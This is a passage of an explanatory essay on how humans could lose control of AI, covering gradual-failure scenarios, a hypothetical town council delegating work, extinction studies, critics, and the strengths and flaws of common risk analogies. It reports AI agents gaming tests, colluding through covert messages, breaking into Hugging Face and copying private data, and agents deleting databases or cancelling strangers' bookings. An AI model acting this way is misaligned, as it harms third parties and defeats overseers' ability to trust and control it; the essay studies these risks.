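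In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives another reason why failure could be gradual. AI systems could game the measures a whole society relies on. An automated police service, for example, could lower the number of reported crimes by discouraging people from reporting them. For a while people would really be getting richer, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong, so there might never be a moment when everyone recognised the problem.

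Christiano's second scenario combines the gradual and sudden accounts. Some AI systems might seek influence, and they would behave well at first because useful systems get more of it. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Meanwhile, society would become so dependent on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or cyberattack might then set off such a failure. Control could also be lost quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that nothing happens.

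### A town council hands over its work

Suppose a town council buys an AI system and gives it more to do over ten years.

1. **Drafting letters.** The system drafts replies to residents and staff check them, which cuts the wait for an answer from six weeks to two days. To reverse this, the council only has to cancel a subscription, since everyone still knows how to write the letters.
2. **Recommending decisions.** The system reads planning applications and recommends an answer, and an officer makes the decision. The two agree in 97 cases out of 100, so when two officers retire, the council saves their salaries. Reversing this means hiring two people and accepting a backlog for a few months.
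3. **Deciding routine cases.** A neighbouring town has stopped checking its system's recommendations and now answers builders within a day. The council does the same so as not to lose them. Reversing this takes a year of retraining, because the remaining officers haven't judged a case from scratch for a long time.
4. **Spending money.** The system pays suppliers and negotiates with their AI agents overnight, which saves 8% of the budget. Nobody on the staff has read the resulting contracts, which run to thousands of pages. Reversing this takes several years, a team of lawyers and a tax rise.
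5. **Reporting results.** The system measures how well services work, writes the councillors' reports and proposes next year's targets, because nobody else can get through so much data. The councillors can still vote to take everything back, but their evidence about whether they should comes from the system. They would first have to pay for an independent inspection, with no obvious reason to order one.

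Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The council gave up much of the deciding when it stopped checking routine cases, and much of the intervening when it let the system spend money. Giving up the sensing was most dangerous, because councillors who can't see a problem have no reason to use the powers they still have. If the system's targets include high satisfaction, it may make complaints harder to file, and councillors will then read that satisfaction is at a record high.

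If only one council is in this state, the problem remains a local scandal, because the national government can send in officials and neighbouring towns can lend staff. This help fails only if the government and the other towns have made the same choices. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". He thought people would eventually be unable to undo this, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI systems, wouldn't want it undone.

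The outcome in this example isn't inevitable. The council could have had officers decide one case in twenty by hand and paid an outside inspector to visit residents. Both would have cost little in the early years. But they would have looked like waste in every year when nothing went wrong, so a council under pressure to save money would be tempted to cut them.

### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, set out with an engineer and a mathematician to test a sceptical hypothesis: that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. He describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

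- **Nuclear war** would probably leave survivors even if AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads.
- **Disease** is a plausible threat but a difficult one. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves.
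- **Climate change** from carbon dioxide wouldn't kill everyone. Much stronger greenhouse gases could, if AI arranged their production on an enormous scale without anyone stopping it.

The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed.

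Vermeer grants that extinction is possible and that someone might build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. But he denies that any of the scenarios could happen by accident. He also rejects shutting down AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He is blunter in the later *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), where he calls predictions of extinction "better understood as prophecies" because they all rely on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold.

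Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* responds to the claim that killing everyone is too difficult. It argues that an AI system that had already taken control wouldn't need exotic methods. The system could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, and it would have no reason to hurry. This is a fair answer, but it assumes the system has already taken control, which is the step that most needs an argument.

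The study is useful against casual talk of everyone dying, but its sceptical result applies only to extinction. A disease that killed 99% of people wouldn't count as extinction, and neither would a world in which people live comfortably but can no longer change anything important. The result therefore doesn't rule out most of what researchers mean by loss of control.

### AI as a normal technology

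The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI is a powerful but normal technology, comparable to electricity. They expect it to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, giving people time to keep it under control with familiar tools such as audits and safety rules. They accept that AI can do serious harm, but reject the idea that superintelligence is about to arrive and overwhelm everyone.

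AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that numerical estimates of doom don't come from any validated method and make guesses look like measurements. It accepts that the evidence for such a risk may come too late, but argues that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it imposes costly policies. The wide range of estimates supports the view that they are unreliable. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites one group of forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200, and another study that gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. The questions differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a gap.

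This criticism applies to confident low estimates as much as to high ones. It also doesn't change the explanation of how control could be lost, because the council example doesn't depend on a probability. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that control would be lost suddenly, but it gives less protection against a gradual loss like the council's, which took ten years of normal decisions. The extra time helps only if people use it to keep checking, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those who do to be at a competitive disadvantage.

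### The people and companies behind the systems

Many critics think the danger comes from the people who build and use AI. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, quoted in the Los Angeles Times column, blames the Hugging Face attack on the humans who failed to set up safe testing conditions. The column also stresses that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards that would have prevented the attack. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk aren't the ones making the decisions, and compared AI executives to bankers before the 2008 crisis. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

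These critics are right that somebody chose to build the systems, connect them and leave them unattended. But a company can be entirely to blame for an accident and still be unable to stop it. Assigning blame helps us decide whom to regulate, but it doesn't help us predict whether the next system will stay within its limits.

The column's most disturbing example also fits the gradual account. The column reports that at the start of the war with Iran, the United States bombed a primary school, killing as many as 180 people, after the military relied on AI to identify the target. A senior American commander said that people always make the final decision, and that AI can cut work that took hours or days to seconds. People remain responsible for such a strike, but an officer with seconds to approve a target may be doing little more than the council's officers, who approved recommendations they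 no longer examined.

Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, grants that people may use AI to oppress and kill each other, and supports international cooperation on safety. He doubts that AI would exterminate humanity, because he thinks a system powerful enough to do so would also be intelligent enough to value people. Intelligence doesn't guarantee that, since a system can understand what people care about without acting on it. His second argument, that people would have comparably powerful AI systems on their side, is better. Those systems would help a great deal if they were reliable and didn't share faults, but systems that companies train in similar ways may well fail in similar ways.

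### Why detailed stories seem more likely

CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, has written that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity. Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Adding a detail can never make a story more probable, because every event that fits the detailed version also fits the vaguer one. If a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17%. Adding a detail with a one-in-five chance, such as the year, lowers it to about 3%.

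People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a broader event that includes it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some judged the chance of a break, and others judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break. The second group gave higher estimates, though a break that follows an invasion is still a break. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

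People can make the same mistake with scenarios about AI. The critic Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* "undeniably vivid" and compared it to a thriller, according to Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about a well-known book on the danger, whose main chapter on misalignment has over 2,000 words about invented aliens and an invented company but cites almost no experiments.

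An outcome can be much more likely than any one story about how it happens. Christiano admits that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", but he still worries because there could be many routes to the same result. If ten stories each have a 2% chance of happening, and no two can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is 20%. The sceptic's best answer is that the routes share assumptions. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* lists some of them, including that superintelligence is possible and that it escapes human control. If all ten stories need a system that can outwit its overseers, and there is only a 5% chance that anyone builds one, their combined chance can't be more than 5%, however many stories people invent.

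Details are still useful. Lifland told AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific ones help people think a situation through. Specific claims can also be checked later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander could show that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was largely right but expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024, when they came in 2022. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, also argues in Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof.

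Nobody can check a forecast of extinction afterwards, but smaller disasters can give an early indication of the risk. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that forecasts AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. If the small disasters keep failing to happen, there is some reason to doubt that the large ones will.

Anyone writing a scenario should therefore tell readers which parts are invented, which steps the outcome depends on, and what evidence would count against the scenario. In the story of the council, the 97 cases and the 8% saving are invented, and the story could be set in a bank instead of a town. The outcome depends on the council losing both the staff who can judge a case and every source of information other than the system. If real councils hand over this much work for ten years and still have both,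 the story is wrong about them.

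## Which analogies explain the risk, and where each one fails

People who explain the risk from AI often have only a minute or two, so they compare it to something familiar, such as a genie, a tiger cub or an atomic bomb. A good comparison saves time, but it can also give the listener a vivid idea of something that isn't true.

### What an analogy can do

People can use an analogy to explain an idea or to argue for a conclusion. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* breaks the second use into steps, with cigarettes as its example. Cigarettes do more harm than good, and governments regulate them. AI might also do more harm than good, so governments should regulate it too. This argument works only if AI is like cigarettes in the ways that matter to the conclusion. Most differences, such as the fact that people smoke cigarettes, have no bearing on whether governments should regulate AI.

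Barnett complains in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024) that people constantly mistake explanations for arguments. He lists ten comparisons, including skluug's comparison to the Terminator, and says they show almost nothing about how real AI systems work while giving the impression that somebody has a detailed model of them.

Barnett's best example comes from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who repeated on a podcast the idea that training AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which could tear your face off when it grows up, however well you raise it. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a creature can turn on the people who raised it. But to show that AI probably will, she needs a reason, beyond the comparison itself, to think AI is more like a chimpanzee than a retriever.

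Commenters on his posts replied that nobody can do without comparisons. One noticed that Barnett himself expects AI systems to be "born directly into our society", which makes them sound like children. Barnett answered that he had meant that passage to be evocative, and added a note saying so. The same commenter challenged him to write a short, vivid message about AI risk for the public without any analogies, and he didn't offer one. In a related discussion, somebody pointed out that even "AI runs on computer chips" makes a beginner think of other things that run on chips, which will help in some ways and mislead in others.

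The replies are right about beginners, and Barnett is right about arguments. Both sides could accept a speaker who uses a comparison to explain one point, says where it stops, and then supports the point with evidence. Three questions help to check a comparison before using it:

1. Which single point does it convey?
2. How does AI differ from the thing in the comparison?
3. What false belief will a listener pick up by taking it too far?

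A satnav shows that a machine can steer towards an outcome without wanting anything. But programmers wrote the rules it uses to find a route, which is why Cotra rejects Google Maps as a comparison for AI in general. A listener who takes the comparison too far will think an engineer can find the faulty line of code in an AI model and correct it. The satnav is still good for its one point, as long as the speaker adds that nobody writes an AI model's rules.

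### King Midas, the apprentice and the genie

In the Greek myth, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and then finds he can't eat. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, uses the story to illustrate a mathematical point. If a system can adjust n things but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, they may hate the result.

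A bottle factory might have 100 units of electricity to divide between its machines and its fans. Each unit given to the machines makes 10 bottles, so with 80 units for the machines and 20 for the fans, the factory makes 800 bottles. A system that maximizes only bottle output will give the machines all 100 units, make 1,000 bottles and leave the staff without fresh air. In this example, the system controls two variables (n = 2), but its objective depends on only one of them (k = 1).

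The owner could add 5 points for every unit used for ventilation, but nothing would change, because the same unit earns 10 points when used for bottles. If he adds 15 points instead, every unit goes to the fans and the factory makes no bottles. Requiring at least 20 units for the fans does work, but he has to think of the fans and everything else he cares about in advance. King Midas had the same problem when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and didn't think to exclude his food.

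The bottle factory analogy comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined an owner who programs the factory for maximum output and is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener also used the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water, can't stop it, and almost drowns before his master comes home. Wiener used it mainly to show the danger of speed, though people now mostly tell it to show the danger of literal obedience. If the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it. Similarly, people may not understand what a fast machine is doing until it is too late to turn it off. Both points are good, but a speaker should choose one and say which.

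Some of Wiener's other tales are less suitable than Midas and the broom, in which nobody wants to hurt anyone. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. That feels like a cruel trick, so the story suggests that something means harm. The genie in the *Arabian Nights* story has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him, so the danger comes from malice rather than a badly worded wish. According to Vice, Wiener had used the genie in 1949 for a different warning, that it won't willingly go back in the bottle.

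But the stories of Midas and the broom both depend on something taking an instruction too literally, and current AI models usually understand what people mean. An article from the Future of Life Institute describes a household robot that is asked for a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house and cooks the cat, but today's chatbots can tell that the owner wouldn't want that.

In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan say they think the old genie stories fit this year's AI agents rather well. One agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Another ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all the backups. Schneier and Raghavan propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant, and they attribute the drift to agents' poor grasp of what people leave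 unsaid.

The incidents are good examples, but the explanation is probably incomplete. Most current models would answer yes if asked whether cancelling strangers' bookings is wrong. As the maths experiment with option A showed, a model can work out the right answer and still give another one. Midas's wish came true exactly as he worded it, but developers can't count on a model to follow their instructions even literally.

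A reader of the essay objected that Midas could have asked for only the rocks he touched to turn to gold. Anyone who takes these stories too far will also conclude that people just need to word their wishes better. The stories also end with somebody powerful cancelling the spell, which AI developers can't count on. A god tells Midas to wash in a river, and the sorcerer comes home.

### The human taste for sugar

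Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the comparison with evolution central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though people had used it for years. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains why people like junk food. Sweet food was a good source of energy for our ancestors, so those who liked it tended to leave more descendants. Natural selection gave them a liking for sugar rather than the aim of having descendants, or even of eating well. That liking led to roughly the same behaviour as those aims would have until people learned to make sweets and fizzy drinks.

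Squirrels hoard nuts, probably without knowing that winter is coming. Yudkowsky and Soares think training may give AI models similar shallow impulses. A model that scored well for pleasing its users may end up with something like an urge to flatter. That is harmless in most conversations but dangerous when the user is losing touch with reality.

This comparison conveys that selecting for a result can produce an aim that only resembles it, and that the difference may not appear until circumstances change. It also improves on the Midas story because it answers listeners who think a clever AI system would surely do what its makers meant. Most people know what food is for and eat cake anyway, which shows that understanding what a process selected you for doesn't make you want it.

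The main objection is that training isn't much like natural selection. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which Barnett wrote with two colleagues at the AI company Mechanize, points out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns during life, whereas training adjusts every weight in the model directly. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* similarly distinguishes between evolution, which produced the brain, and the learning that the brain then did itself. Evolution therefore had only an indirect influence on what people came to want.

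The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fill around 750 megabytes. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion numbers, all of which training can change. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome.

Barnett and his colleagues think human learning is a closer parallel. A child who grows up where everybody believes that lending money at interest is immoral will very likely believe it too. In this case, they argue, you do get what you train for. Barnett's earlier post also quotes the researcher Quintin Pope's criticism that Stone Age people and modern people are more like two separate training runs than one trained system in two environments, because each person learns afresh. On this view, the sugar story doesn't show one system failing when its surroundings change.

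*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* ("gradient descent" is the usual method of adjusting a model's weights) suggests comparing training to dog breeding instead of evolution. Developers choose the training examples and decide what to reward, as breeders choose which dogs have puppies, and most breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The essay says training should work better than breeding because it doesn't have to wait for lucky mutations. But it also says a superintelligent dog might replace people with better owners.

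Defenders of the evolution comparison also have an answer to the example of dog breeding. One points out that breeders wanted pugs with flat faces and got pugs that can't breathe properly. Selection controls the traits that somebody checks, but other traits change along with them.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that training and natural selection differ but deny that this is reassuring. They argue that the genome is so small that natural selection had to find simple solutions. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive, and it took fewer genes to build people who really were friends than to store a complete guide to faking it, but an AI model has room for such a guide.

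That reply is ingenious, but it gives up part of the analogy. If training differs from evolution in ways that make genuine friendliness less likely, evolution is a poor guide to what training will produce. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist says the differences aren't relevant to the lessons he draws. He is right about the modest claim that selecting for good results doesn't guarantee the intended aim, but the differences matter a great deal to the claim that an AI system's aims will almost certainly be alien to ours.

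Human learning isn't entirely reassuring either, since many people with honest parents cheat. A speaker can use the sugar analogy to explain the modest claim, but the models that learned to choose option A are better evidence for it because actual training produced them.

### A child hires an adult

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) asks the reader to imagine being eight years old and inheriting a trillion-dollar company. The child has no adult to trust and has to hire someone to run the company, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make. The child can't check references, and can judge candidates only by inventing interviews and trials.

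Some of the applicants are "saints", who want to help, some are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and some are "schemers", who want the company for themselves. The child can ask for their plans, but can't tell a good plan from one that just sounds good. If the child picks the adult who makes the same decisions the child would make, the company ends up with an eight-year-old's judgement, or with a schemer who can imitate it. A trial period doesn't help much, because the sycophants and schemers will behave perfectly until it ends.

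The child stands for the developers, and hiring stands for training, which selects a model by how it behaves. The story shows well that good behaviour in a test can have several explanations, and that a weak judge may not be able to tell them apart. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* recommends it for combining several difficulties in one story. That helps a patient reader, but someone who hears the story once may remember only that the adults were dishonest.

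Cotra says the analogy isn't perfect, and reports that optimists find it too much like a story about people, since advanced models may have no long-term goals. The applicants in the analogy also arrive with their motives, whereas training produces whatever a model has in place of motives, so the risk doesn't require a model that was secretly evil from the start.

Her next example avoids this problem. She shows the reader some red objects, all the same shape, and calls them "thneebs". Then she shows one object with the same shape but a different colour, and another that is red but has a different shape. Most people think the one with the same shape is the thneeb, while neural networks usually go by colour and choose the red one. Both answers fit the examples, so neither is a mistake. This example is less exciting than the trillion-dollar company, but it shows how training can produce the wrong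 result without a villain.

Developers also have advantages that the child lacks. They can run the same interview thousands of times, examine part of what happens inside the model, and use other models to check for problems. Cotra's optimists hope that AI systems will report each other's misbehaviour, while her pessimists expect the schemers to cooperate. The child also hands over everything on the first day, which a sensible company wouldn't do. Anyone who tells the story should add that developers have better tests than an eight-year-old does, though nobody knows whether those tests are good enough.

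### The tiger cub

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CBS News in 2025 that people are like somebody with a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. The analogy takes ten seconds to say, needs no explanation, and conveys that how something behaves while it is weak may not predict how it will behave once it is strong.

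The tiger cub analogy works so well because everybody already knows what grown tigers do. That is also where it fails, because nobody has that kind of knowledge about future AI. Starting out small and cute doesn't show that an animal will become dangerous, since Barnett's golden retriever starts out that way too.

The tiger cub analogy suggests that the danger from AI is a killer instinct, which tigers have because their ancestors had to hunt. *The Selfish Machine* explains that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive, so intelligent aliens might well be selfish and hungry for power, but that optimists think AI is different because it hasn't gone through that struggle. People who fear AI can answer that a robot sent to fetch coffee may resist being switched off just because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. This separate argument doesn't depend on a killer instinct, so the analogy hides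 it. A speaker who uses the tiger cub should say plainly that nobody knows whether AI will turn out to be as dangerous as a tiger.

### Gorillas and ants

Worries about being outmatched are older than most of these comparisons. In AI Podcast's *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI*, Russell says it is easy to see that making something smarter than yourself might be a problem, and mentions that Alan Turing was lecturing about it in 1951.

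In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, and Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* made the comparison famous as "the gorilla problem". Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. Poaching, disease and the clearing of their forests endanger them, even though hardly anyone hates gorillas.

The gorilla comparison conveys that the less capable side can lose control of its future without a war. But gorillas didn't build people, choose what people learned or test them before release, as developers do with AI systems. The comparison also suggests that intelligence alone explains human dominance, when a single unarmed person in the forest is no match for a gorilla. People became dominant by cooperating and by passing on knowledge and tools over thousands of years. Supporters can reply that AI systems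 may also cooperate and share what they learn, probably faster than people do. That could be true, but the comparison isn't evidence for it.

The anthill analogy shows indifference even more clearly. In Stephen Hawking's well-known 2015 version, somebody in charge of a hydroelectric project floods an anthill without any malice towards ants. In an online discussion, one person described trying to explain AI risk to their father, who thought it was about powerful tools in the hands of people with different values. The writer realised they had left out the main point, that AI systems themselves could pursue the wrong goals. Stating that point and adding a comparison with building a highway through an anthill helped. This is a single conversation, but it shows how the analogy should be used, to support a point that the speaker also makes in plain words.

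The anthill analogy fails in part because people can talk to AI models, and the models learn from human writing, so they contain a great deal of information about what people value. Builders have no such connection to ants. The analogy also makes the gap look so wide that nothing the ants did could matter. Yet even builders may have to stop work in Britain to protect great crested newts, because enough people cared about newts to pass a law. A speaker who uses the analogy should explain that the outcome depends on what the more powerful side values, and that people still have some influence over what AI values.

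### The grandmaster and the aliens

When people ask exactly how an AI system would defeat them, a common answer is an analogy to chess. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that believing Garry Kasparov is a brilliant player means expecting him to win, even if you can't predict his moves. Anybody who could predict every move would play as well as he does.

The chess analogy, in which you can predict that Kasparov will beat you without predicting his moves, is a good reply to someone who rejects the whole risk because nobody can describe the attack in detail. But it assumes an opponent who is trying to beat you, so it doesn't explain why an AI system would act against people. Chess players also start with equal pieces, can see the whole board and have to follow the rules. People would start with an advantage because they control the power stations, the armies and the off switch, and even an amateur has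 a much better chance with an extra queen. Outside chess, a brilliant plan may also fail because of a delayed delivery or a suspicious clerk.

An example from Wiener illustrates part of this point. In 1960 he reported that a checkers program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning, though it was still clumsy in the endgame. He used this result to argue against the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. The example is less dramatic than the Kasparov analogy, but it describes something a machine actually did.

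The analogy of a message from aliens is about complacency. In a 2014 newspaper article, Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek asked whether, if a superior civilisation wrote to say that it would arrive in a few decades, we would just tell it to call when it got here. They thought people were treating AI in roughly that way. The analogy makes it seem odd to wait until the last moment, but it was fairer in 2014, when governments paid the subject almost no attention.

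In the alien analogy, the aliens would come whatever people did, but AI systems exist only because companies build them. A listener who forgets this may conclude that AI's arrival is inevitable and that nobody is responsible for it. Aliens would also share no history with us, while AI models learn from human books and conversations.

Some defenders say aliens are a good analogy for AI because nobody knows what they would be like, so the comparison suggests nothing specific. Barnett replies that when he hears "alien" he thinks of a Hollywood species bent on extermination. He also recalls that people in online AI safety circles accept comparisons to aliens much more readily than comparisons to domesticated animals, even though people have actually met domesticated animals. He admits that his recollection isn't data, but he is right that a comparison shouldn't be held to a lower standard because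 its conclusion is popular.

### Nuclear weapons and engineered germs

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They compared only how serious the risks are. Hinton went a little further, saying that everybody loses a nuclear war and that the same is true if AI systems take over. On this view, rival countries have a reason to cooperate even if they distrust each other.

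Russell's 2014 essay also uses nuclear physics, but to show that leading experts can be badly wrong about what is impossible. Its title alludes to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Within about a day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example doesn't show that experts are wrong about AI, since experts have also dismissed many things that never happened.

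Comparing AI to nuclear weapons leads people to think of misuse, because a bomb doesn't pursue anything and stays in its silo until somebody launches it. Misuse already worries more Americans than autonomous agents do. The comparison also misleads people about how control would work. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and have no everyday use, while millions of people use AI at work and anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can copy them. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but there is no equally simple sign of a dangerous AI system. A speaker can say that the stakes may be comparable and then add that the danger from AI includes systems that act without anyone telling them to.

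The philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers the analogy of an engineered virus, which becomes steadily harder to contain once it gets out. It is the only one of these comparisons that centres on copying, and it quickly explains why an early response does much more good than a late one. But a virus doesn't plan or do useful work for a business. It also spreads through human bodies, while every copy of an AI model needs a computer that somebody owns and pays for.

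Two people who disagreed about comparing AI to pathogens nearly agreed in the end. One accepted that countries may pursue both AI and biological weapons because they look powerful, without appreciating the danger of losing control of them. He objected to the general claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens. The other suggested starting with the fact that amateurs are free to invent programming languages but not viruses, then explaining why AI belongs with viruses. Both versions state a specific similarity, which the speaker still has to defend.

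### The employee you can't fully trust

Cotra also says that training a model is more like hiring and training an employee than building a machine. The employee may believe in the company's mission or only want the money. In 1960, Wiener used a much darker analogy, slavery. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and completely obedient, and that the two don't go together. He thought that many clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome must have dominated their less intelligent masters.

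An employee is probably the most practical comparison for most audiences, because people already know how companies guard against dishonest staff. They limit who can see the accounts, require a second signature on large payments and send in auditors. A bank does this without believing that any particular clerk is a thief. The comparison conveys that trust should depend on what somebody has access to and how well others can check their work.

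*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects to suspicion that no behaviour could remove. It gives the example of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. This could be a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The essay responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that a chatbot's friendly answer is weak evidence about its aims, because training would have produced friendly answers whatever its aims were.

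Each side is partly right. Suppose one colleague in a million is a poisoner, and poisoners bring cookies exactly as often as everyone else. Then the chance that a colleague who brings cookies is a poisoner is still one in a million. So behaviour that fits both explanations equally well should neither reassure nor alarm anyone. The two sides really disagree about the starting estimate. For colleagues, it comes from long experience of offices where almost nobody gets poisoned. For advanced AI systems, people have only a few years of experience with weaker models, some of which gamed their tests.

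Unlike an AI system, an employee has a reputation to protect and can go to prison. An employee is also one person, while a company may run ten thousand copies of the same model, so a single flaw can appear in all of them at once. The word "employee" also makes it easy to imagine resentment or greed. The speaker should explain that the checks are there because nobody can verify what the system will do, not because it has a grudge.

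### Corrections to add

| Analogy | Point it conveys | Main difference | Correction to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Midas and the genie | Getting what you asked for can be a disaster | Current models often understand what people mean | Better wording isn't enough, because a system may understand and still do something else |
| Sorcerer's apprentice | A fast process can outrun the person who started it | A master comes home and stops the broom | Nobody is waiting to undo the damage |
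| Taste for sugar | Selecting for a result can produce a different aim | Training adjusts the whole model, and developers choose the examples | This can happen, but evolution doesn't show how often |
| Child hiring an adult | Good behaviour in a test can have several explanations | Developers have better tests, and training creates the "applicant" | No villain is needed |
| Tiger cub | Weak and friendly now doesn't mean safe later | We know how tigers grow up | Nobody knows which animal this is |
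| Gorillas | The less capable side can lose control of its future | Gorillas didn't build or test people | People still choose what to build |
| Anthill | Indifference can kill | AI models learn from human writing | What the system values can still make a difference |
| Chess grandmaster | You can expect to lose without knowing how | Chess starts with equal sides and a conflict | Somebody still has to explain why there would be a conflict |
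| Message from aliens | A warning is a reason to prepare | Companies build AI, and it isn't on its way by itself | The arrival isn't fate |
| Nuclear weapons | Some harms are so large that rivals should cooperate | A bomb does nothing until somebody uses it | An AI agent may act without a new order |
| Engineered pathogen | Copies are hard to contain once they spread | A virus doesn't plan, and AI needs computers | Say which similarity you mean |
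| Untrustworthy employee | Limit access and check the work | One model can have thousands of copies and no fear of prison | The checks don't assume a grudge |

Most of these comparisons explain how an aim could go wrong or how people could be outmatched, but not both. The Midas story is about a wish that goes wrong and has no opponent, while the gorillas were outmatched by humans without having wished for anything. Cotra's story of the child comes closest to covering both, but it takes several minutes to explain and has the child hand over the whole company at once.

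None of these analogies describes a gradual loss of control, in which each step saves money and nobody notices the last one. Midas discovers his mistake when he tries to eat, and the sorcerer's apprentice discovers his when the room floods. Writers have to describe the council's decisions directly, without an analogy, because the difficulty is that those decisions look so ordinary.

No analogy can show how likely a disaster is, either. Someone can understand the tiger, the ants and the grandmaster and still have no idea whether the chance is 1% or 50%.

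## Saying that an AI "wants" something or "went rogue"

A writer who uses no analogies still has to choose verbs, and nearly all the verbs for purposeful action come from descriptions of people. Some critics object to saying that an AI agent "wants" a higher score, "tries" to get one or "goes rogue".

The attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good case for testing such words. Journalists have described it in very different ways, and two long reports from August set out what happened. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, wrote one of them, a technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the three researchers found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the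 safety research group Redwood Research.

### The test and the attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent got a practice target from a test called ExploitGym and had to break into it through one particular flaw. Under the instructions, any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to see everything the models could do.

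ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into through the intended flaw, so many agents had no honest way to pass. Agents given these targets looked for ways to cheat, and while doing so they discovered how to leave messages for each other.

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared tools, handed out work and developed rules for settling conflicts. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own test, because the results would help the others. About 700 helped break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They got into parts of the systems that run its service and copied private data, including code. Around 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public with more safeguards.

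### What the agents were after

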